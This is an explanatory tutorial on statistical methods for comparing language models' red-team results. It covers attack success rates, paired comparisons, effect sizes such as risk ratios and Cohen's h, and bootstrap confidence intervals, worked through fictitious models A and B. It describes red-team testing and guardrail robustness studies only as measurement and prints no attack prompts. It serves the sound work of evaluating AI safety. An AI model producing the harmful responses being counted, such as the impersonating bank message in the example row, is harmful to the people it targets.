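# Subgroup analysis and bootstrap effect sizes in language model safety comparisons

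## What a red-team comparison of two language models records

In a red-team test, people or programs send a language model requests meant to draw out harmful responses, and count how often they succeed. The name comes from military exercises, where a red team plays the enemy. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence.

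Many claims from red-team tests are comparative, such as the claim that model B is safer than model A. They are also statistical, because the tests use only a few hundred or a few thousand of the requests that users could send. To weigh such a claim, a reader needs an effect size, which measures how large the difference is, and some idea of how much chance could have changed it. Analysts often estimate the role of chance with the bootstrap, which uses a computer to resample the data many times. Subgroup analysis then breaks the result down, for example by harm category or language, and at that level it is easy to mistake noise for a finding.

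### From a response to a rate

In early tests, people improvised their attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to get harmful replies from it. At each turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the whole attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types. Because each worker improvised the conversation with a randomly assigned model, the models did not all face a common list of requests.

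HarmBench, a public benchmark, has a fixed list of 400 prompts on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page covers the responses of 81 models to all 400 prompts. A classifier (a model trained to sort text) labeled each of the 32,400 responses safe or unsafe.

In data of this kind one row records one response. It holds the prompt, the prompt's harm category, the name of the model, the text of the response, and the label that a judge gave it. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. Whichever it is, its output is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Two invented rows:

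| Prompt | Harm category | Model | Response | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a message that impersonates a bank | Fraud | A | Writes the message | 1 |
| Request for a message that impersonates a bank | Fraud | B | Declines and explains why | 0 |

A model's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts to which it gave a response that the judge labelled harmful. It equals the number of 1s in that model's rows divided by the number of prompts, and a lower ASR means a safer model. Some developers instead publish the share of responses that were not harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a harmless response rate of 96.34%, which corresponds to an ASR of 3.66%, and OpenAI uses a score named not_unsafe for GPT-5.5 Instant.

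An ASR depends on the test setup as well as the model. Kaur lists the other factors: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and by what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these can change the ASR even if the model stays the same. For example, Opus 5's rate of 3.66% was measured without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions and the model always reasons before it answers, the rate is 1.46%.

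The ASR also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. So an ASR of 20% on hard prompts does not mean that a fifth of all user prompts lead to harm. It can still be used to compare two models if both are tested with the same prompts, settings and judge. Judges also make mistakes, possibly more on one model than on the other, but it is easier to start by assuming that the judge is always right.

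### The running example

Models A and B and their results are fictitious. Each model answers the same 400 prompts once, 50 in each of eight harm categories, and a judge labels all 800 responses. The table groups the prompts by which model gave a harmful response.

| Harm category (50 prompts each) | A only | B only | Both | Neither | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9 | 3 | 6 | 32 | 15 | 9 |
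| Harassment | 7 | 2 | 5 | 36 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 7 | 5 |
| Weapons | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy | 8 | 4 | 6 | 32 | 14 | 10 |
| Cybercrime | 10 | 2 | 4 | 34 | 14 | 6 |
| Medical misinformation | 2 | 7 | 3 | 38 | 5 | 10 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 3 | 4 | 38 | 9 | 7 |
| **All** | **48** | **24** | **30** | **298** | **78** | **54** |

Model A gave harmful responses to 78 of the 400 prompts, an ASR of 19.5%. Model B handled 48 of those 78 safely and failed on the other 30. B also gave harmful responses to 24 prompts that A handled safely, which brings its total to 54, an ASR of 13.5%. The difference in ASR, always taken as A minus B, is 6.0 percentage points.

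A discordant pair is a prompt on which exactly one of the two models gave a harmful response. There are 72 of these, 48 where one model gave the harmful response and 24 where the other did. On the remaining 328 prompts, either both models gave harmful responses or neither did. Those prompts cancel out of the difference between the models' rates, which is why (48 − 24)/400 also gives 6.0 percentage points.

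### How far chance can move a rate

The comparison is meant to show how the models would do on all the requests of this sort that could have been on the list, not just these 400. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an observed ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability of attack success, so calling one system safer on the basis of two ASRs is a claim about those probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The models add a second source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random, so model A might decline a request tomorrow that it answered today.

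The comparison can also be limited to the 400 prompts themselves. In its *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, from February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty is greater for the second because it includes the chance involved in which questions were selected. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population. The calculations below concern the wider population, because that is what people usually mean when they call a model safer.

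The standard error is a measure of this play of chance. Imagine that the testers repeat the whole exercise many times, each time with 400 fresh prompts of the same kinds. Model A's ASR might come out at 18% on one occasion and 21% on another. The standard error is the typical spread of those results around the true rate (their standard deviation, to be exact). Nobody has to run the repetitions, because for a rate p built from n labels of 0 or 1 there is a formula:

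standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error for model A is √(0.195 × 0.805 / 400) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points, and for model B it is 1.7 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, halving it takes four times as many. The formula is also valid only if the testers drew the prompts independently, which they didn't if many of the prompts are rewordings of one request.

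A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it, which gives 15.6% to 23.4% for A and 10.2% to 16.8% for B. The 95% is a property of the procedure. If the testers repeated the exercise many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It does not follow that A's true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 15.6% and 23.4%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, lists this reading among the common errors and reports such misunderstandings even in people with advanced statistical training.

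Published results do not always include intervals. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its most successful attacking model had an attack success rate of 10.27% against Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval of 8.83% to 11.91%. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HarmBench scores, where higher is safer, of 0.65 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.66 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, without intervals. If those scores are shares of 400 prompts, each has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the models differ by roughly four prompts, which is too few to rank one above the other.

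In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Why it helps to give both models the same prompts

Comparing models A and B requires estimating the difference between them, which has its own standard error. Their intervals overlap between 15.6% and 16.8%, but that overlap alone does not mean the data cannot separate the two models.

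Suppose first that A and B had answered two separate lists of 400 prompts. Their errors would then be unrelated, and the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

√(1.98² + 1.71²) = 2.6 points

For a difference of 6.0 points, the 95% interval is 0.9 to 11.1 points. The interval excludes zero even with this cruder calculation, despite the overlap.

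But the models answered the same list, and some prompts are harder to withstand than others. If the failures of A and B were independent, we would expect both models to fail on about 10.5 prompts (78 × 54 / 400), but the table shows that both failed on 30. So when a list happens to include many hard prompts, both ASRs rise and the difference between them changes little. The calculation for separate lists wrongly counts this shared movement as noise in the difference.

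A paired comparison removes it by taking the difference prompt by prompt. Each prompt scores +1 if only A gave a harmful response, −1 if only B did, and 0 if the two did alike. The mean of the 400 scores is 0.06, the same 6.0 points as before. With b for the number of prompts on which only A failed and c for those on which only B failed, an appendix to *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error of this mean as

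standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

The standard error of the difference is √(72 − 24²/400) / 400 = √70.56 / 400 = 8.4 / 400 = 0.021, or 2.1 points. The interval narrows to between 1.9 and 10.1 points. With separate prompt lists, the testers would have needed about 620 prompts for each model to reach the same precision.

Pairing helps more when the two models' failures coincide more. In the running example, the paired error is 80% of the unpaired error. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* compared models on the same 100 questions before and after further training, and there the percentage ranged from 18% to 91%. Miller expects even unrelated models' scores to correlate positively, calls the reduction in error "free", and recommends pairing wherever practical.

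The paired calculation needs the results for individual questions. A reader who has only the two percentages, 19.5 and 13.5, cannot recover the 48 and the 24 from them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes unpaired methods for cases where a developer has published only overall scores.

### What a p-value adds

Discordant pairs are also the easiest way to explain p-values. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. Here, the null hypothesis is that when exactly one model fails on a prompt, that model is equally likely to be A or B. Each of the 72 discordant pairs is then like a fair coin toss. Seventy-two tosses give 36 heads on average, and a split at least as lopsided as 48 to 24, in either direction, occurs less than 1% of the time.

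That probability is the p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true is a mistake called the inverse probability fallacy, which the same review of 55 studies found to be common. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to such misinterpretations.

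So chance alone is a poor explanation for the overall gap between A and B, but the breakdown by category is less certain. Model A gave more harmful responses in seven of the eight categories, but in medical misinformation B gave 10 and A gave 5, and in weapons the difference is only two prompts. Real comparisons are also uneven across categories. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored slightly below its recent models on harmful requests sent without a system prompt, and traces the gap mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating, two of the 16 areas it tested.

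The comparison of models A and B should establish how large the difference is, in terms that someone choosing between them could use, and whether it holds in every category. It should also establish whether the exceptions, especially medical misinformation, could be due to chance.

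## Effect sizes for attack success rates

Models A and B have attack success rates (ASRs) of 19.5% and 13.5%. An analyst can compare them by subtracting one rate from the other, dividing one by the other, or first converting both to a different scale. The choice matters because two rates can look far apart on one scale and close together on another.

### Four measures for two rates

The simplest measure is the risk difference. "Risk" is the medical statistician's word for the probability of a bad outcome, in this case a harmful response. With pA and pB for the two ASRs,

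risk difference = pA − pB = 0.195 − 0.135 = 0.060, or 6.0 percentage points

This number is useful for deciding whether to switch from A to B because it converts directly into a count of harmful responses. On 10,000 requests as hard as those in the test, B would give about 600 fewer harmful responses than A, or about one fewer for every 17 requests.

The risk ratio divides instead of subtracting:

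risk ratio = pA / pB = 0.195 / 0.135 = 1.44

Model A gave harmful responses 1.44 times as often as B. A developer might prefer this ratio when asking what share of the failures a new round of safety training removed. The same difference can be reported as 44% more harmful responses for A or 31% fewer for B, depending on which model is the baseline. The ratio is much closer to 1 if the analyst counts harmless responses instead, because the rates are then 80.5% for A and 86.5% for B, and B's rate is only 1.07 times A's.

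The odds ratio avoids that last problem. The odds of a harmful response are the number of harmful responses divided by the number of harmless ones, which gives 78/322 = 0.242 for A and 54/346 = 0.156 for B.

odds ratio = [pA / (1 − pA)] / [pB / (1 − pB)] = 0.242 / 0.156 = 1.55

Counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones changes an odds ratio of 1.55 to 1/1.55. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, also produces odds ratios, so analysts who adjust for language or harm category usually end up with one. Readers may mistake it for a risk ratio. The two are nearly equal when harmful responses are rare, but for ASRs of 90% and 60% the risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 6.

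Paired data allow a second odds ratio, which compares the models within each prompt. It uses only the discordant pairs and equals 48/24 = 2.0. Both 1.55 and 2.0 are correct, so anyone publishing an odds ratio should state which kind it is.

Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, takes more explaining. It first converts each rate into an angle, using the arcsine (the angle, in radians, that has a given sine), and then subtracts:

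h = 2 arcsin √pA − 2 arcsin √pB = 0.915 − 0.752 = 0.16

Rates close to 0% or 100% vary less by chance, so a gap of a given size is easier to detect there. In an example from Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), with 46 cases in each of two groups, a significance test has a 48% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 45%, but an 82% chance of detecting one between 25% and 5%, although both gaps are 20 points. The arcsine conversion stretches the two ends of the scale so that equal values of h are equally easy to detect.

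The effect size h is useful for planning a test. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) lists 392 cases per group as the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting an h of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. This figure assumes two separate groups, not a paired comparison.

### Where the measures disagree

The table includes two harder cases alongside the overall comparison. The first is a pair of models with very low ASRs. The second is the weapons category of the running example, in which A gave two harmful responses to 50 prompts and B gave none.

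| Measure | All prompts (19.5% v 13.5%) | Rare harm (1% v 0.1%) | Weapons (4% v 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 6.0 points | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.44 | 10 | undefined |
| Odds ratio | 1.55 | 10.1 | undefined |
| Cohen's h | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

In the rare-harm case, one model fails ten times as often as the other. A million such requests would produce 10,000 harmful responses from one model and 1,000 from the other, and if the harm is serious, few people would call the models similar. But the risk difference is under one percentage point, and h is lower than it is for models A and B. By the usual labels for h, which start at 0.20 for "small", the difference is negligible.

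An h of 0.14 correctly indicates that the difference between the two models is hard to detect in a test, but it does not measure how much damage that difference does. With a separate list of prompts for each model, testers would need more than 800 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The ratios are undefined for the weapons category because they require dividing by zero. A common fix is to add a small constant to each count, but the constant then largely determines the result. Adding 0.5 to each model's count gives a risk ratio of 5, and adding 1 gives 3. Cohen's h is defined for a rate of zero. Here it is 0.40, more than twice the value for the full list, although it rests on two responses. Cohen's correction for observed rates of zero lowers it to 0.26. The risk difference of 4.0 points is the easiest to check, since it is two prompts out of 50. Its uncertainty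 still needs care because, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out, the standard formula gives a rate of zero an interval with no width.

### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Cohen proposed 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 as small, medium and large values of h to help researchers choose a sample size before they had any data on the effect they were looking for. In *A Power Primer* he writes that he set the values subjectively. He intended a medium effect to be "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". A small effect would be noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect would be as far above medium as small was below it.

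Cohen took his examples from psychology and human growth. He used the same three numbers (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) for differences between averages, where a small effect is about the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. For rates, 5% against 10% is a small difference, and so is 40% against 50%. In a safety test, failure rates of 5% and 10% would mean that one model fails twice as often as the other.

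Cohen also advised researchers not to use the labels when theory or experience in their field could supply exact values. He noted that a given h corresponds to a roughly constant difference in percentage points only for rates between 5% and 95%. Many ASRs of current models are below 5%, as are both rates in the rare-harm case. The labels also don't depend on what the responses contain, so an h of 0.16 gets the same label whether the extra responses are insults or weapon designs.

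### A published use of h

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a language model. Each guardrail classified 1,445 prompts once. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of these prompts, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Young measured accuracy, the share of prompts for which a guardrail refused a harmful request or allowed a harmless one.

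Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. But its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones, a fall of 57.2 points. Young reports this as an h of 1.30 and calls it very large. (From the rounded percentages the formula gives 1.29.)

Cohen's h adds almost nothing to the 57.2 points for a reader who wants to know how much worse the guardrail did. It could help in comparing falls that start from different levels, although it can also change their order. ShieldGemma-2B fell by 38.6 points, from 66.2% to 27.6%, and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell by 37.9 points, from 84.8% to 46.9%. The h values are 0.79 for ShieldGemma-2B and 0.83 for Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B therefore has the smaller fall in points but the larger h, and only its h passes Cohen's threshold of 0.8 for a large effect.

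The label also depends on which cut-offs the analyst uses. Young calls effects below 0.2 small, those from 0.2 to 0.5 medium and those of 0.5 or more large, and describes these cut-offs as the standard conventions. An h of 0.6 is therefore large by Young's cut-offs but only slightly above medium by Cohen's.

An effect size cannot show why accuracy fell. Young tested each guardrail on public prompts and on new ones, and the two sets differ in more than novelty. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through, such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, scores lower on the new set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26.2 points, but Young's totals imply that it caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so most of its fall comes from the mix of prompts. By the same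 calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so its accuracy on harmful prompts did fall. Young suspects that the public prompts were in Qwen3Guard's training data, but acknowledges that the gap cannot prove this.

The labels are uninformative when gaps are very large. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports h for ten code-writing models that produced insecure code far more often under attack than on ordinary tasks. The values range from 1.77 to 2.15, so every effect counts as "large". The differences in percentage points, from 73.8 to 87.9, are easier to interpret.

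### When the judge gives a grade

All four measures use labels of 0 or 1, which leave out how bad a harmful response was. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded the actions of AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) on a seven-level severity scale. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still permitted a leak to another party. Analysts can convert grades back into an attack success rate by choosing a cutoff above which a response counts as harmful, but the rate then depends on the cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) therefore varies the cutoff when comparing eight ways of judging responses.

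Two other effect sizes use the grades themselves. Suppose that a judge scores five responses from each model from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful):

| Model | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1.58 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the means divided by the typical spread of scores within a model:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / pooled standard deviation = (2.0 − 1.0) / 1.32 = 0.76

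When both models have the same number of responses, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. Dividing the difference in means by it removes the units, so an analyst can compare a result from a judge who scores from 0 to 4 with one from a judge who scores from 1 to 10. However, d changes whenever the spread of scores changes, even if the means stay the same. Using d also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 represents the same increase in harm as the step from 3 to 4, which is a strong assumption.

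The probability of superiority depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a random response from A scores higher than a random response from B, with ties counting as half. Here, "superiority" means more harm. The five scores for each model make 25 pairs. A's score is higher in 15, the two are equal in 5, and B's is higher in 5.

probability of superiority = (15 + 5/2) / 25 = 0.70

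A probability of superiority of 0.50 means that neither model tends to score higher. Cliff's delta puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no difference. It is the share of pairs in which A scores higher minus the share in which B does, here (15 − 5)/25 = 0.40. It always equals twice the probability of superiority minus 1. If the only grades are 0 and 1, Cliff's delta is the risk difference. For models A and B on the full list, it is 0.06, and the probability of superiority is 0.53.

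McGraw and Wong introduced the measure in 1992 as a "common language" effect size. In their example, which the note *CL* reproduces, a randomly chosen young man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman 92% of the time. They assumed that scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, but many later researchers calculated versions without that assumption (Ruscio and Gera, 2013). One of these versions, from *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000), suits grades with many ties.

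Both d and the probability of superiority can miss a few very severe responses. If model C scores 1 on all ten responses, while model D scores 0 on six, 1 on two and 4 on two, both means are 1.0 and d is zero. The probability that D scores higher, counting ties as half, is only 0.30, which makes D look safer, yet D gave the only two extremely harmful responses. If the top grade means something like usable instructions for a weapon, those two responses should decide the comparison.

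A comparison can report the share of responses at each severity level. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) does this for unsafe responses, with four levels from negligible to high. A comparison can also average only the worst cases. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported both the mean risk score and the mean over the worst 5% of prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher overall mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower mean in the worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78). This reversal is modest. Abhishek and colleagues also claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but no pair with similar means in their main results table differs by nearly that much.

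### Choosing a measure

A sound report first gives the absolute rates with their counts, because readers can calculate all four effect sizes for rates from them. It should then report one effect size that the analysts chose before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever one makes the difference look largest, perhaps without noticing.

*SHARP* shows how much can depend on whether scores are compared by subtraction or division. Abhishek and colleagues write that the models differ far more in their worst cases than in their means. This is true by subtraction, since the highest and lowest scores are 6.7 apart in the worst 5% and 2.0 apart in the overall mean. It is false by division, because the highest score is 5.0 times the lowest in the worst 5% and 13.6 times the lowest in the overall mean. Subgroup results can also flip. In the running example, the gap between A and B is larger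 for fraud than for harassment in percentage points but smaller as a ratio.

The best measure to report depends on the decision it will inform. The risk difference suits a choice between two models for the same job, and the risk ratio suits rare harms, as long as neither count is zero or close to it. Odds ratios are suited to regression models, and Cohen's h to planning sample sizes. For graded scores, analysts should report the share of responses at the most severe level alongside whatever average they choose.

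## How the bootstrap puts an interval around an effect size

A short formula gave an interval of 1.9 to 10.1 percentage points for the difference between models A and B. Intervals for other effect sizes are harder to derive. The risk ratio of 1.44 needs its own formula, and an average over the worst 5% of responses needs a derivation that few analysts would attempt. The bootstrap replaces these derivations with one procedure that a computer can apply to any effect size.

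The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. Testers can't collect thousands of fresh lists to see how much the result varies, but they have one list, which should resemble the population it came from. The bootstrap uses that list in place of the population and draws new lists from it. The spread of the results across the redrawn lists estimates the spread across fresh ones. The name refers to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps, since the procedure needs no data beyond the original list.

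### The procedure for models A and B

1. Draw 400 prompts at random from the 400 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Keep both models' labels with every prompt drawn.
3. Compute A's ASR minus B's on the redrawn list.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and store the 10,000 differences.
5. Sort the differences and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which cut off the lowest 250 and the highest 250.

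Because each prompt goes back into the pool after it is drawn, a redrawn list repeats some prompts and omits others. On average, about 253 of the 400 prompts appear at least once. If prompts did not go back, every redrawn list would contain the same 400 prompts in a different order, and the difference would always be 6.0 points.

One redraw might contain 51 prompts on which only A failed and 22 on which only B failed, for a difference of 29/400, or 7.25 points. The next might contain 43 and 27, for a difference of 4.0 points. Each prompt changes the difference by a quarter of a point, so the ends of the interval must fall on quarter points. With 10,000 redraws, the lower end is typically 1.75 or 2.0 and the upper end 10.0 or 10.25, which agrees with the formula.

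The second step keeps A's and B's labels paired. Redrawing them separately would lose the advantage of the shared list and give an interval of roughly 0.9 to 11.1 points, the same as for two separate lists.

For a simple average like this one, the bootstrap just reproduces the formula's result, so Miller regards it as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the effect size is complicated. The risk ratio is a slightly complicated effect size. Only the third step changes, with the program dividing the two ASRs instead of subtracting them. The interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.9, and it extends further above 1.44 than below it because ratios have a longer upper tail. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give a symmetric interval of 1.07 to 1.81, which is too low.

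### Percentile, studentized and BCa intervals

The interval from the fifth step is the percentile interval, the most common kind in the evaluations of 2026. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, reports 90% percentile intervals for every analysis. The percentile interval works well if the redrawn results scatter evenly around the observed value and their spread would be about the same whatever the true value was. Statisticians have developed two refinements for when these conditions fail.

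The studentized interval, or bootstrap-t, estimates how many standard errors to allow on each side instead of assuming 1.96. For every redraw, the program computes a standard error as well as a difference, and combines them into

t\* = (redrawn difference − observed difference) / redrawn standard error

The 95% interval then runs from

observed difference − (97.5th percentile of t\*) × standard error

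to

observed difference − (2.5th percentile of t\*) × standard error

The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval because it measures how far a sample can overshoot its source. If the original list overshot the population by that much, the true difference is lower than the estimate by the same amount. The method needs a standard error for each redraw, which can come from a formula or from a second bootstrap inside the first, though the second bootstrap can be slow.

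The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) keeps the sorted redraws of the percentile method but reads them at different points. Its bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of redraws that fall below the observed value. If the share is one half, z₀ is zero. Its acceleration, a, measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes, and the program estimates it by leaving out each prompt in turn. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the two reading points are

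Φ( z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96) / (1 − a × (z₀ ± 1.96)) )

When z₀ and a are both zero, the interval's endpoints are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redraws. If 45% of the redraws fall below the observed value and a is zero, the endpoints move down to the 1.4th and 95.6th percentiles.

For the difference between A and B, the three intervals agree to within about the value of one prompt, so the choice hardly matters. They differ more when the effect size has a skewed distribution, as ratios with small counts do, or when the estimate is biased. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) contains an extreme case. It scored how sharply a model's internal activations separate contrasting prompts, using 16 pairs and 1,000 redraws. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on harmful content, the score was 8.37, but its percentile interval ran from 3.64 to 7.95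 and so excluded the score itself. According to the paper, the score is too high because it uses whichever direction in the activations best separates those particular pairs.

BCa would not fix that result, because more than 97.5% of the redraws lie below the estimate. With zero acceleration, the formula would take both ends of the interval from the top 2.5% of the redraws. An analyst who sees this pattern should change how they compute the estimate, for example by choosing the direction on one set of pairs and scoring it on another.

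No version of the bootstrap interval is reliable with few prompts or few harmful responses. Bowyer and colleagues found that formula-based error bars are usually far too narrow in that setting as well.

### How many redraws are enough

Two bootstraps of the same data differ slightly because each uses different random draws. In the running example, the ends of the interval typically move by about 0.2 points from one run to the next with 1,000 redraws and by about 0.06 points with 10,000. There is little reason to use more than 10,000, since 0.06 points is already less than the value of one prompt. *RideWay* found that some of its intervals stayed the same when it increased the number of redraws from 500 to 2,500.

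More extreme percentiles need more redraws because fewer results lie beyond them. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) widened its intervals to allow for 11 comparisons at once, and notes that 10,000 redraws then leave only about 23 results beyond each end of an interval. It used 200,000 redraws for a separate set of 34 comparisons.

### Redrawing within categories

The testers chose exactly 50 prompts for each harm category, but an ordinary redraw might contain 58 fraud prompts and 43 weapons prompts. A stratified bootstrap draws 50 prompts from fraud, 50 from harassment and so on. This is the better choice if a repeat of the test would also have 50 prompts per category. If the category counts had instead arisen by chance, for example because the testers sampled from user traffic, the ordinary redraw would be correct.

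For models A and B, stratifying lowers the standard error from 2.10 to 2.07 points. The reduction is small because the difference between the models varies far more between prompts than between categories. It would be larger if A were much worse on every fraud prompt and much better on every privacy prompt. *SameFact* (2026), which tested how models respond to the same safety facts through different interfaces, redrew its matched pairs of prompts within each combination of experimental factor and context.

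### What to redraw as a whole

All these calculations treat the 400 prompts as 400 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that the testers wrote 80 requests in five wordings each. If A writes the fraudulent bank message when asked in one wording and B declines, the same will probably happen with the next wording. We then learn less from the five results than we would from five unrelated requests.

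The size of the loss depends on the correlation between the paired differences (the scores of +1, 0 and −1) within a request. For m rewordings per request and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five rewordings and a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.6, which raises it from 2.1 to 3.4 points. Although the labels are the same, the interval now includes zero, running from −0.6 to 12.6 points.

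| Correlation within a request | Growth in variance | Equivalent number of separate prompts | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.9 to 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 286 | 1.1 to 10.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 222 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 154 | −0.6 to 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 95 | −2.4 to 14.4 |

A bootstrap can account for the correlation without anyone estimating it. The program draws 80 requests with replacement and keeps all five rewordings of each, with both models' labels. The request is then the resampling unit, meaning that the bootstrap redraws it as a whole. A useful rule is to redraw whatever the testers would have to collect afresh if they repeated the test. Choosing the wrong unit can distort the interval far more than choosing the wrong type of interval. In the running example, the type of interval shifts the ends by a quarter of a point, while redrawing rewordings instead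 of requests would make the interval about 40% too narrow.

### The formula for clustered data

Miller gives a clustered standard error, which does the same job without resampling. A cluster is a group of related prompts, here the five rewordings of one request. For the paired comparison, with d for the score of a single prompt and d̄ for the mean score of 0.06, it is

standard error = √( sum over clusters of [ sum within the cluster of (d − d̄) ]² ) / n

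The ordinary formula squares each prompt's deviation from the mean and adds up the squares, while the clustered formula adds up the deviations within a request before squaring the total. If only A fails on three of five rewordings and the models have the same result on the other two, the sum of the squares is 2.7, but the square of the total is 7.3 because the larger deviations are in the same direction. If only A fails on one rewording, only B fails on another, and the models match on the rest, the sum of the squares is 2.0, but the square of the total is only 0.1 because the deviations mostly cancel.

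This calculation uses only the differences between the two models. A request that succeeds against both models in all five wordings raises both ASRs and makes each harder to estimate, but its five differences are all zero. Clustering can therefore matter much more for one model's ASR than for the gap between two models.

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages; 1.88 times on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several languages; and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with 250 clusters and found average ratios of 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 as the clusters became larger or more strongly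 correlated. All these ratios are for a single model's score.

### Repeated answers, red-teamers and raters

Testers often put the same prompt to a model several times, in which case the program should redraw prompts and keep all the answers to each prompt together. Suppose they asked each of the 400 prompts five times, and each model's five answers to a prompt always got the same label. The data would contain 2,000 rows per model but no more information than one answer per prompt. An analyst who redrew individual rows would report an interval of 4.2 to 7.8 points, less than half as wide as the correct one.

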